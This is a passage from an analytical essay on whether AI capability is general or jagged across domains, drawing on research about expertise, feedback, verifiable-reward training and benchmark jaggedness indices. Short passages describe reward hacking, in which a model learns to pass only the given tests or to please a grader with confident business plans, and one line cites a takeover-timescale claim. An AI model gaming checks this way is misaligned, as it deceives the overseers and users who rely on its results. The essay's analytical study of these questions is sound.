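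*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests several ways schooling could improve reasoning and memory. Pupils learn better strategies and get more skilled at taking tests, and lessons may demand more of their memory and reasoning than a job would. A child who learns to break a problem into parts can use that habit in many subjects. Thorndike and Woodworth would have called this habit a shared element, like Be.'s habit of allowing for low guesses. The schooling results are therefore compatible with the theory of identical elements, if some elements occur in a great many tasks.

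A similar argument concerns the Flynn effect, the rise in test scores from one generation to the next. According to *To g or Not to g?*, some researchers call the rise "hollow" because people have improved more on certain tests than on others, while other researchers reply that better conditions allow people to specialise. Reasoning scores have tended to rise more than scores for acquired knowledge, which is hard to explain if people have only learned more facts.

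Whether schooling raises one ability or many may not matter much for AI, because a developer who wants a broad system could train it on an equally broad curriculum either way.

### What the human species has learned

Natural selection shaped the human brain in people who gathered food, made tools and lived in small groups. None of them had more children because they could do calculus or work out an orbit, yet their descendants can do both and have walked on the Moon. Modern professions are too recent for evolution to have supplied a separate ability for each. Yudkowsky, in essays such as *The Power of Intelligence*, concludes that the brain must have a general ability to learn, and Bostrom argues along similar lines. If so, a machine with more of that ability should do better than people at almost everything, including tasks nobody designed it for.

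Yudkowsky adds that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Sotala takes this as a hint that fairly limited improvements to a mind can produce very large gains in its abilities.

The usual reply is that culture supplied the knowledge. Nobody involved in the Moon landings worked out how to get there from first principles. The United States gave leading roles in the programme to German engineers who had already built rockets, so even this leap into a new domain relied on people with relevant experience. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The explorers had brains as good as anyone's, but didn't know which plants were safe to eat or how to prepare them.

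Culture can't be the whole explanation, though, because a chimpanzee that grows up among people has access to much of the same culture as a child but learns very little of it. Bostrom, quoted by Sotala, points out that animals do not reach human abilities even when "intensely trained by human instructors". People must therefore have an unusually broad ability to learn from others, as well as a culture to learn.

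The difference between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer comes partly from a better brain and partly from thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. We can't credit the whole difference to a fourfold increase in brain size, so we can't assume that another improvement of that kind would bring an equally large jump.

Humanity as a whole can fly planes, prove theorems and perform surgery, but hardly anyone can do all three. Humanity gained this range because billions of people specialised and shared their results. This collective range is good evidence for something like Bostrom's collective superintelligence, but weaker evidence that a single system with great skill in one field will have great skill in another.

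The evidence is also selective. We are impressed by calculus and spaceflight because people succeeded at them, and we tend to leave out domains where people have long tried and mostly failed, such as long-range political forecasting.

If general ability depends on culture, language models already have much of that culture from their training on human writing. The cultural reply is therefore less reassuring than it may seem to people hoping for narrow AI.

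### Breadth through practice

Sotala starts from the same research on expertise that supports the case for narrow skill but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. His 2017 paper divides expertise into two parts. One is a large stock of learned representations, which an expert uses to recognize what is normal in a situation and what to pay attention to. The other is simulation, in which the expert imagines how events will unfold.

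Sotala illustrates the first part with a story from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on a kitchen fire, but it had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Moments later the floor collapsed. The real fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He couldn't explain at the time why he had left, and he initially attributed the decision to extrasensory perception. His experience of ordinary kitchen fires had taught him what to expect, and this fire didn't match.

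As an example of simulation, Sotala describes a professor who predicted what would happen when Poland moved from socialism to a market economy. The professor considered only three quantities: inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. The forecast was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than expected because the government was reluctant to close unproductive plants. The professor could have added the government's caution to the model later. Less expert forecasters considered only two of the quantities and mostly followed their political leanings.

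According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, and he suspects that working memory sets the limit. Sotala argues that an AI could have a much larger working memory and run far more detailed simulations. It could also build representations faster. The Go program AlphaGo trained for perhaps a year before it beat Lee Sedol, who had been a professional since 1995. Unlike a person, a program can study many games in parallel.

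Nothing in this argument requires transfer. Even if a firefighter's representations are useless in economics, an AI could learn both sets.

#### Superforecasters

Sotala's main human example comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run. Volunteers estimated the chances of events such as North Korea launching a new missile or Greece leaving the European Union by a certain date. The best of them, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, had no special expertise in most of the subjects but still outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to classified information.

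The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and what happened, counted as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. On a question with two possible outcomes, a perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5, and a forecast that gives 100% to the wrong outcome scores 2. One superforecaster gave an 80% chance that Saudi Arabia would refuse to back cuts in oil production. It did refuse, so the score was 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. In the first year, superforecasters averaged 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

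They did this largely by breaking questions into parts. One question was whether investigators would find the radioactive element polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Bill Flack first asked whether polonium, which decays quickly, could still be detected after so many years, whereas many people would have started by asking whether Israel had poisoned Arafat. He read a Swiss laboratory report until he was satisfied that it could be. He then listed how the polonium could have got there: Israel or Arafat's Palestinian enemies might have poisoned him, or someone might have contaminated the body later. He also noticed that two teams were testing the remains and that a positive result from either would be enough.

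Sotala suggests that an AI could follow the same procedure on a larger scale. One process would keep track of the main question while others researched each possibility and reported back. Among the human forecasters, teams scored between 0.05 and 0.10 better in the first year than individuals with similar training, even though each member had to read much of the same material separately.

The case counts against a strict version of the view that skill stays in its domain, because amateurs beat specialists on the specialists' own subjects. But it doesn't show that the superforecasters' ability was unlimited in scope. All their questions asked for the probability of a public event by a fixed date, and they practised on many of them and saw their scores, so one could describe them as experts in short-range forecasting. They also borrowed specialist knowledge when they needed it, as Flack did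 from the Swiss laboratory. If nobody had published a report on polonium, he could still have broken the question into parts, but he would have been stuck on the first one.

#### The price of practising everything

An AI system could become skilled in many domains without any transfer between them. Suppose that each of 100 domains takes 10,000 hours of practice, or a million hours in total. A person who practised for 2,000 hours a year would need 500 years to learn them all, while 1,000 copies of an AI system, each working at human speed without a break, would need about six weeks. These numbers are invented, and the plan would work only if developers could combine what the copies had learned and if training in one domain didn't damage skills in another.

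If transfer from one domain halved the work needed to learn each of the others, the total would fall from a million hours to 505,000. The research on far transfer is therefore better evidence about how much work a broad AI would take than about whether one is possible.

Besides computing time, each domain requires someone to supply realistic tasks and a way to tell good performance from bad. Without transfer, the hundredth domain costs as much as the first. A company would have good reason to pay for training in programming, which has millions of potential customers, and less reason to pay for training in antique clock repair. So even with no technical obstacle, we might get systems that are superhuman where the market is large and mediocre elsewhere.

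In some domains, however, money can't buy enough practice. Sotala separates domains that an AI can simulate perfectly from those it can't. Chess and Go have fixed rules, so a program can practice as much as needed by playing against itself, and he thinks mathematics and software security can also be learned largely without outside contact. Physics would probably require new experiments. An AI learning social skills can simulate people only as well as it already understands them, so it needs outside data to find its mistakes.

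Sotala answers that plenty of such data exists. Forums, videos and social media record a vast number of human interactions, and an AI could learn from them by predicting what people did next, as chess players study a grandmaster's games by guessing each move before looking it up. He notes that fairly crude statistical methods could already predict people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could.

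Records have a limitation that he doesn't fully address. A transcript of a negotiation shows how the other side responded to the offer someone made, but not how they would have responded to a different one, which a better negotiator needs to know. A chess program can go back and try another move, but nobody can rerun a past negotiation. An AI could get around this by negotiating with many real people and varying its offers, so in this domain it would need access to people as well as computing power.

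Slow feedback is another obstacle. If a treatment takes five years to show its effect, a thousand copies of the system will still wait five years for the first result. Pandemics and wars between major powers are too rare to practise on, and each has been different from the last. Small errors in the initial measurements also limit weather forecasts, because the errors grow over time and extra practice can't supply measurements that nobody took.

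Sotala proposes one way an AI could reduce the practice it needs in each new domain. It could first become very good at mathematics, programming and computer science, where practice is easy to get, and then use those skills to design software that learns faster or from less data. A better learning method would help everywhere, even in a negotiation, where the mathematics itself might be useless. Superhuman ability in domain A would therefore give us more reason to expect superhuman results in B if A were AI research than if A were chess.

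It is uncertain how far that could go. Sotala ended an early draft of the paper by saying that an AI takeover within days or weeks seemed to "remain within the range of plausibility". The abstract of the revised manuscript omits that timescale and concludes only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence. An AI with a better learning method might need ten negotiations where a person needs a hundred, or learn more from each clinical trial, but it would still have to wait for a five-year trial to finish.

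## The case that skill follows feedback

Sotala describes slow results and rare events as obstacles to an AI's practice, and they hold people back too. On the third view, such obstacles largely determine where anyone becomes skilled, regardless of intelligence. If AI systems learn in a similar way, their abilities will be uneven, but we should be able to predict where they will be strong.

### Weather forecasters and intelligence analysts

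By the early 1990s, psychologists disagreed about whether experts deserve their reputation. Those who studied physicists or chess players were mostly impressed, while those who studied clinical psychologists mostly were not. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two groups disagreed because they had studied different kinds of work.

Shanteau sorted occupations by how well their experienced members perform. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians and accountants do well. Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts do badly. Length of training doesn't explain the difference, since psychiatrists train for many years.

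Sotala uses two of these occupations to show how Shanteau's explanation works.

| | Weather forecaster | Intelligence analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The same kind of forecast, over and over | Often unlike any earlier case |
| Evidence | The same criteria each time | Very different clues from case to case |
| Outcome | Known soon | Sometimes never known |
| Study of mistakes | Formal tools and objective measurements | Mostly subjective judgement |

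Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days in a year. If it rains on only 50 of them, she knows her estimates are too high, and by how much. An analyst who gives a 70% chance that a government will fall within two years sees only one outcome, and either outcome is compatible with the estimate. Someone who reads the analyst's forecast might also prop up the government, and then nobody learns whether it would have fallen without that help.

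Johnston, in *Reducing Analytic Error*, instead blames the analysts' record on the narrowness of their expertise, which is closer to the view that skill stays in its domain. The Good Judgment Project is some evidence that feedback matters, because it gave political forecasters definite questions, deadlines and numerical scores, as weather forecasters have. The superforecasters' average Brier score improved from 0.25 in the first year to 0.07 in the second, though the second year's questions may have been easier. The evidence that they beat professional analysts is weaker. According to Sotala, the claim comes from a *Washington Post* editor's account of what one participant said, and the intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it.

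### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein approached expertise from opposite directions. Klein had spent years studying professionals with good intuition, such as a fire lieutenant who left a kitchen before its floor collapsed. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt he knew each one well enough to tell how they would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he remained just as confident about the next candidate.

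Kahneman and Klein mostly agreed when they compared their evidence, though they had expected to disagree. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, their 2009 paper, sets out two conditions for skilled intuition. The domain must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between cues a person could identify and later events or the results of possible actions. The person must also have had a good opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

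Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests come back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how when researchers first asked, so the researchers took them through particular cases and found a range of cues. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

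Validity can be high even when outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but better choices reliably improve the player's chances, so practice improves play.

Feedback alone is not enough to produce skill, as the stock market shows. A trader finds out within seconds whether a price rose or fell, and can do so thousands of times a year. But Kahneman and Klein treat predictions about individual shares as having almost no validity, because any public information that reliably predicted a price would already have changed it.

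Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid and was often right. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands between them, so he was spreading the disease himself. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback "wicked".

Professions are often too broad to analyze this way. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are uneven in this way. A prediction about AI should therefore name a task, such as reading a scan when a biopsy will later confirm the diagnosis, rather than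 a field such as medicine.

### How much practice explains

If skill comes from learning stable patterns, practice should matter more in predictable activities. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) tested this by pooling 88 studies with 11,135 participants. Each study compared people's performance with the time they had spent on activities designed to improve it.

The average correlation was 0.35, so practice statistically explained about 12% of the variation between people (the square of the correlation). Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2018) published a correction, *Corrigendum*, and *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the revised figures.

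| Field | Variation explained, 2014 | Variation explained, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | Less than 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

Macnamara et al. also had raters judge how predictable each activity is, based on how much the situation can change while a person plans and acts. Practice explained 24% of the variation in performance for highly predictable activities such as running, 12% for moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. These figures predate the correction, which may have changed them slightly.

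The feedback view predicts this pattern, but measurement error could also explain it. Performance in an unpredictable activity depends more on luck, so researchers measure it less accurately, which lowers any correlation. Practice could help just as much in an emergency as in a race and still appear to explain less of the variation in performance.

The percentages also describe differences between people, so they are a poor guide to how much each person improved. If every pilot in a squadron has practised for exactly 1,000 hours, practice explains none of the differences in their skill, even though none of them could fly without it. The 1% for professions is particularly hard to interpret. It comes from only 321 people, who worked in programming, military flying, football refereeing and insurance sales. Programmers can get very fast feedback, so the low figure for this mixed group is weak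 evidence for or against the view that skill follows feedback.

Anders Ericsson, who helped train the digit memorizer SF, thought that Macnamara et al. had counted too many activities as practice, including competitions. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) kept only the results that met stricter criteria. Practice then explained 29% of the variation, or 61% after a correction for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson had earlier rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had cited as evidence for practice. They also point out that chess players in one study reported from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice before becoming masters, so other factors must matter too.

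Both groups accept that people need training to become experts, and they mostly disagree about the overall size of its effect. Ericsson and Harwell, drawing on music academies, describe the best training as one in which a teacher sets a goal and the student makes repeated attempts, with immediate feedback on each. AI developers have automated much of this process for tasks that a computer can mark.

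### Training on verifiable rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Developers can then train it further using verifiable rewards, which are signals from an automatic check of whether an answer is right. One common version works like this:

1. The developers choose a problem that a program can mark, such as an equation with a known solution or a piece of code with a set of tests.
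2. The model makes several attempts, say eight. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. The marking program gives each correct attempt a 1 and each incorrect attempt a 0.
4. The training software compares each mark with the group's average. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct attempt scores +0.75 and an incorrect one −0.25.
5. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word choices in the correct attempts more likely and those in the incorrect attempts less likely.
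6. The cycle repeats with many other problems.

The check depends only on the result, so nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. The model can therefore find methods that no person has written down, which could let it surpass the best human experts.

The model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every mark then equals the average. The tasks therefore have to be hard enough that some attempts fail but easy enough that some succeed. The model also gets one mark for a whole attempt, which doesn't show which step was wrong, whereas a music teacher can point to the bar where a student made a mistake.

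People and models can learn the wrong lesson from a poor check. If a program counts as correct when it passes five tests, the model may learn to write code that returns the expected answers to those five and fails on everything else. The physician with unwashed hands had the same problem, because his hunches kept coming true for reasons other than skill.

### Karpathy's argument

Andrej Karpathy has used this training method to explain why AI is jagged. In a November 2025 post, which Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, Karpathy compares neural networks with ordinary software. Programmers write ordinary software by specifying every step, but to make a neural network they specify an objective and let an automatic search find a network that meets it. Karpathy concludes that the best predictor of which tasks AI will do well is whether the results can be verified, because this determines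 how far an AI can "practice" a task.

He says the task must be resettable (the system can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). These requirements are close to Kahneman and Klein's second condition, long practice with clear feedback. His examples of fast-improving tasks include mathematics, code and anything resembling a puzzle with a correct answer.

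Without such a check, developers have to hope that skill generalises from other tasks, or use "weaker means like imitation", according to the fuller copy of the post on MarketNews. Karpathy expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

In a later post, also quoted by Willison, Karpathy contrasts two OpenAI products. The free voice mode stumbled over very easy questions, while the best paid coding model could work for an hour and reorganise an entire code base. He attributes the coding model's progress partly to verifiable rewards. But Willison notes that the voice mode ran on a much older model, so the contrast may be due as much to the model's age as to feedback.

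Another of Karpathy's examples creates a difficulty for his argument. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach summarises a talk in which Karpathy discusses models that are excellent at code but give bad advice about whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The question about coffee mugs without steam also has a correct answer. A developer could write thousands of similar questions with an answer key, and a program could mark them.

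A model won't necessarily be good at a task just because the results can be checked. Developers also have to collect suitable problems and train the model on them, and the model has to succeed occasionally before that training. Verifiability therefore better predicts where developers could make a system superhuman than where they already have.

### What the view predicts

The next table applies this view to eight tasks, assuming that developers make a serious effort at each. The entries for AI are predictions based on the available feedback, and measurements of AI systems may not match them.

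| Task | Feedback | Expected human level | Expected AI level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program checks every step | High | Far above the best people |
| Code with thorough tests | Automatic and fast, but tests miss some faults | High | Above the best people |
| Tomorrow's weather | Daily and exact, with long records | High | Above people, within limits set by measurements |
| Diagnosis of common diseases | Often good, sometimes late or missing | Good, but worse for unusual cases | Above people where records include confirmed diagnoses |
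| Choosing job candidates | Slow, and missing for those rejected | Poor | Somewhat above people, with many mistakes |
| Managing a company | Slow and mixed up with luck | Mixed | Competent, but below the best managers |
| Literary fiction | Readers disagree about what is good | High for a few writers | Competent, but below the best writers |
| Politics ten years ahead | One result after ten years | Little better than guessing | Little better than guessing |

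The AI is predicted to judge job candidates better than people do, even though the feedback is poor. This prediction follows from research comparing human judgement with simple formulas. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 such studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and people in 8, with no difference in the other 65. People struggle to notice weak cues and apply them inconsistently, whereas a formula fitted to a large set of records can include them and apply them the same way every time. The formula's predictions are still often wrong, but less often than a person's.

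An AI can therefore become superhuman fairly easily at a task that people do badly. An AI that chose slightly better job candidates than any personnel manager would count as superhuman, but its advantage would be far smaller than a chess program's over a grandmaster. "Superhuman in domain B" can describe a lead of any size, and if skill follows feedback, the lead should usually be slight where the cues are weak.

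If skill follows feedback, AI should fall below people mainly where people receive feedback that the AI does not. For example, a manager learns from seeing a colleague's expression change during a difficult conversation, but usually nobody records this. Persuasion is a useful test of this view because a chatbot can sometimes find out within minutes whether someone has changed their mind.

How well a system's successes predict success in a new domain depends more on what the mastered domains have in common than on how many there are. Superhuman results in formal proof, chess and programming are good reason to expect similar results in another task that a computer can mark. They are much weaker evidence about running a company, because all three domains share favourable conditions, such as automatic marking, that running a company lacks.

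### Skill without an automatic check

Language models have already learned from human writing to do many things that no program can grade, such as writing a letter of condolence. This is a serious objection to any version of the view in which skill requires a checker.

Karpathy answers that imitation is a weaker method. There is no obvious reason for a model that learns to continue text as people would to become much better than those people. If the writers were poor judges, as personnel selectors tend to be, the model will learn poor judgement.

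A model that imitates a person's judgements can nevertheless be more accurate than that person. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses, and compared the two on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A clinician might judge the same patient differently on different days, while the model applied that clinician's usual method every time.

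Goldberg's models could use only the cues that their clinicians already used, which limited this improvement. A language model learns from many people who have each noticed different things, so we should expect it to do somewhat better than a typical expert on some unchecked tasks, and perhaps better than any individual. But unlike practice on formal proofs, imitation alone gives it no way to discover something that none of its sources knew.

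Developers can also create feedback where none exists naturally. They can build a simulator, like those airlines use to train pilots, or have a second AI model grade the first one's work, perhaps using criteria written by an expert.

A grader is most useful where recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Kahneman and Klein describe a creativity test in which people look for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find "sky", but everyone can see that it fits. Weaker chess players can also appreciate a brilliant move once a stronger player explains it. In domains like these, even a grader less skilled than the model could help it improve.

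The model may learn to raise its marks without giving better advice. Suppose a grader gives business plans an extra point for sounding confident, regardless of their quality. With enough training, the model will write very confident plans and earn higher marks, but the companies that follow its advice may do no better. Training with a simulator can go wrong in a similar way, so developers would still need some results from real companies, which arrive slowly.

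A weaker version of the view survives these replies. Without a checker, superhuman skill is harder to achieve and less certain, and how much harder depends on how well people or machines can judge an answer before its consequences appear. The table's predictions for management and fiction are therefore its least secure, and they could fail if developers found good enough graders.

### Domains that nobody could predict

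Better feedback cannot help in a domain that has no patterns to learn. Larrick and Feiler observe in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience provides accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. This is a reason to separate tasks that only lack feedback from tasks that are unpredictable in principle.

Hiring is an example of missing feedback. An employer sees how the people it hires perform but never finds out about the ones it rejected, some of whom might have done better. It could learn more by hiring a few applicants at random, or by following rejected applicants' careers elsewhere. Either would be expensive, but would supply information that a person or an AI could use.

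Weather several weeks ahead is closer to being unpredictable in principle. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) explains that the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially. It estimates that detailed simulations are useful for about ten days, after which an average of past weather for the same place is more accurate.

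An invented example shows why more intelligence would extend this range only slowly. Suppose that errors double every two days and that a forecast becomes useless once its error is 32 times the original one. Since 32 is 2⁵, this takes five doublings, or ten days. In general,

useful range = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error).

Halving the initial error extends the forecast range by two days, the time an error takes to double. Forecasters would need measurements 32 times as accurate to extend the range from ten days to 20, and 1,024 times as accurate to reach 30. Heninger and Johnson argue that quantum uncertainty rules out perfect measurements, so some limit would remain even for a mind with unlimited computing power. That mind could still predict averages, such as how much rain usually falls in July, if the climate were stable.

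Kahneman and Klein place long-range political forecasting in this category too. They cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers, and conclude that the task is impossible. The finding alone doesn't establish this, because the experts also had very little feedback and might have failed to learn cues that do exist. A thought experiment in the same article is more persuasive. Hitler, Stalin and Mao each began as a fertilised egg that could easily have been female. Had they been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, but nobody could have predicted their sex from political information.

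Share prices are hard to predict partly because traders have already used the available information. An AI that understood companies better than every other trader might find cues they had missed, and profit from them until they caught up. Its advantage would depend on its rivals, so the failure of human traders doesn't show that an AI must fail too.

People may also still be far from the limits that do exist, as Sotala points out. He notes that people can predict political events up to about a year ahead with reasonable accuracy, but their accuracy falls towards chance at three to five years. An AI might predict well two years ahead and still fail at ten. It could also gain a great deal without long-range forecasts, by noticing changes sooner and responding to them better. Kahneman and Klein classify warfare, like poker, as highly uncertain but also high in validity, because good moves reliably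 improve the chances of success.

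## How uneven current AI systems are compared with people

The image of a jagged frontier comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper that Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues released in September 2023, before Karpathy began to write about "jagged intelligence". They ran an experiment to test whether access to an AI model made management consultants better at their own work.

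The 758 participants worked for Boston Consulting Group. Each completed a baseline task, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One kind of task was to come up with a new product and plan how to sell it. The other was a brand-strategy case in which the spreadsheet figures were misleading unless the consultant also noticed a clue in interview notes.

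Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts that, on the product work, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and received quality ratings about 32% higher than those without it. On the brand case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction. GPT-4 read the spreadsheet correctly but missed the clue, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

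Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the tasks GPT-4 could and couldn't do a jagged frontier, because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. But they measured people using GPT-4, so the drop in performance on the brand case partly reflects misplaced trust, and a consultant who ignored GPT-4 would not have done worse. One misleading case is also too few to measure how jagged the frontier is, which requires scores on many tasks and a common scale.

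### An index of jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose such a scale. For each task, they work out how many standard deviations the system is above or below the human average:

z = (system's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation.

They count any z above 3 as 3, and any z below −3 as −3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the z-scores across all N tasks:

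J = √[(1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²],

where z̄ is the average z-score. A system that is two standard deviations better than people at everything has a J of 0, and so does a system that is two standard deviations worse at everything.

The worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. People averaged 6.24 on the contest, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, so its z-score was (13.2 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99. On the puzzles it scored 41%, while people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, so its z-score was −1.02. The average of the two z-scores is 0.49, and each is about 1.5 from that average, so J is 1.5.

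| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro was better at both, but it had improved more on the puzzles, so its profile was smoother.

Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method, and J depends a lot on choices that have little to do with the AI system, such as which people supply the baseline. The contest average comes from strong mathematics students. If ordinary adults had taken the contest, both models would almost certainly have reached the limit of 3 in mathematics, and J would have been about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one.

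The tests' maximum scores also affect J. A system that answered every question correctly on both tests would get a z-score of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, because people's puzzle scores vary more relative to the gap between their average and the maximum. Its J would be 0.47, even though neither test could detect any weakness in it.

The limit of 3 causes a more serious problem. Suppose a system is 4 standard deviations above people at negotiation, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches, and 40 above them at mathematics. Both scores count as 3, so J is 0 and the system appears even. Morris and colleagues need some limit, because a task that no person can do would otherwise produce an infinite score. They also suggest a method based on medians, which extreme scores distort less. But with the limit, we can't use the index to tell whether a system that has passed people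 everywhere is far ahead in every domain or only slightly ahead in most.

The limit can also make a system look smoother as it becomes more uneven. Here is an invented example:

| | Mathematics (z) | Negotiation (z) | J with the limit | J without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 3 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Newer system | 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

Negotiation has improved by two standard deviations and mathematics by seven. The index records only the negotiation improvement in full, so it falls by half even though the true spread more than doubles.

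### Four scales instead of one

In a broader comparison from the end of August 2026, researchers combined the scores of many AI models on many benchmarks with people's published scores on the same tests, and fitted a statistical model that places both on shared scales. They grouped the people into nine tiers, from the average person to committees of experts.

The researchers first tried a single scale, which worked poorly because people and models find different tests hard. Most people get nearly everything right on simple visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single scale can't rank people above those models on one test and below them on the other.

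The researchers therefore gave each test-taker four abilities, much as a student can be strong in algebra and weak in essay writing. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights, which show how much it depends on each ability. The expected score is roughly

g + (1 − g) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d),

where the θs are the test-taker's abilities, the *a*s are the benchmark's weights, *d* is its difficulty and *g* is the score from pure guessing. S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the weighted abilities exactly match the difficulty. On a test with four options per question, a test-taker at that point would be expected to score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 63%.

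The researchers named the four scales after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

| Scale | Typical tests | Best AI models, August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Above the average person, near skilled generalists, below experts | Level with experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, hard mathematics | Above every human tier | Already passed |
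| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software projects | About level with skilled generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and general-knowledge tests | Below people, but nobody had run these tests on recent models | None |

AI's lead over people in science is less impressive than test scores make it look. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81% and people with doctorates in chemistry scored 43%. The test covers more chemistry than any one chemist remembers, so scores depend on breadth of recall as well as skill at research.

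The data are also very sparse, with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six per test-taker on average. When the researchers fitted the model to these scores alone, repeated runs produced different sets of scales. They got a stable set only by assuming that each new release in a family of AI models tends to improve on the last and that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything.

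The second assumption is strong, given how little chess masters' skill helps them elsewhere. None of the expert scores in the data comes from the visual puzzles that define fluid intelligence, so the experts' lead on that scale, and the projected date when AI will catch up, depend largely on this assumption. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently. In those four, the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence but about to pass every human tier on agentic tasks.

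The order of the scales is more reliable than the dates. The models' advantage over people was largest on tests of scientific knowledge and much smaller or absent on abstract puzzles.

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

*Humanity's First Exam* examines the bottom of the profile. A model that scores 97% on easy questions still gets 3% of them wrong, and someone who relies on it every day needs it to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues therefore calculated a stricter score. They collected four answers to each of the four variants in a family of questions, and counted the family as passed only if all sixteen answers were correct.

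The table compares this score with accuracy on a single try. The last column shows what the stricter score would have been if each model's mistakes had fallen at random, which is the single-try accuracy raised to the sixteenth power.

| Model | One try | All sixteen correct | All sixteen, if mistakes were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
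| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The weakest of the 18 models, a small and cheap one, passed 18.6% of the families. All four models in the table did much better than they would have if their mistakes were random, so their errors must be concentrated on particular questions. This is especially true of GPT-6.2 Astra, which nearly always gets a given question right or nearly always gets it wrong. It was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and four tries at the same question raised the chance of at least one correct answer only to 97.9%.

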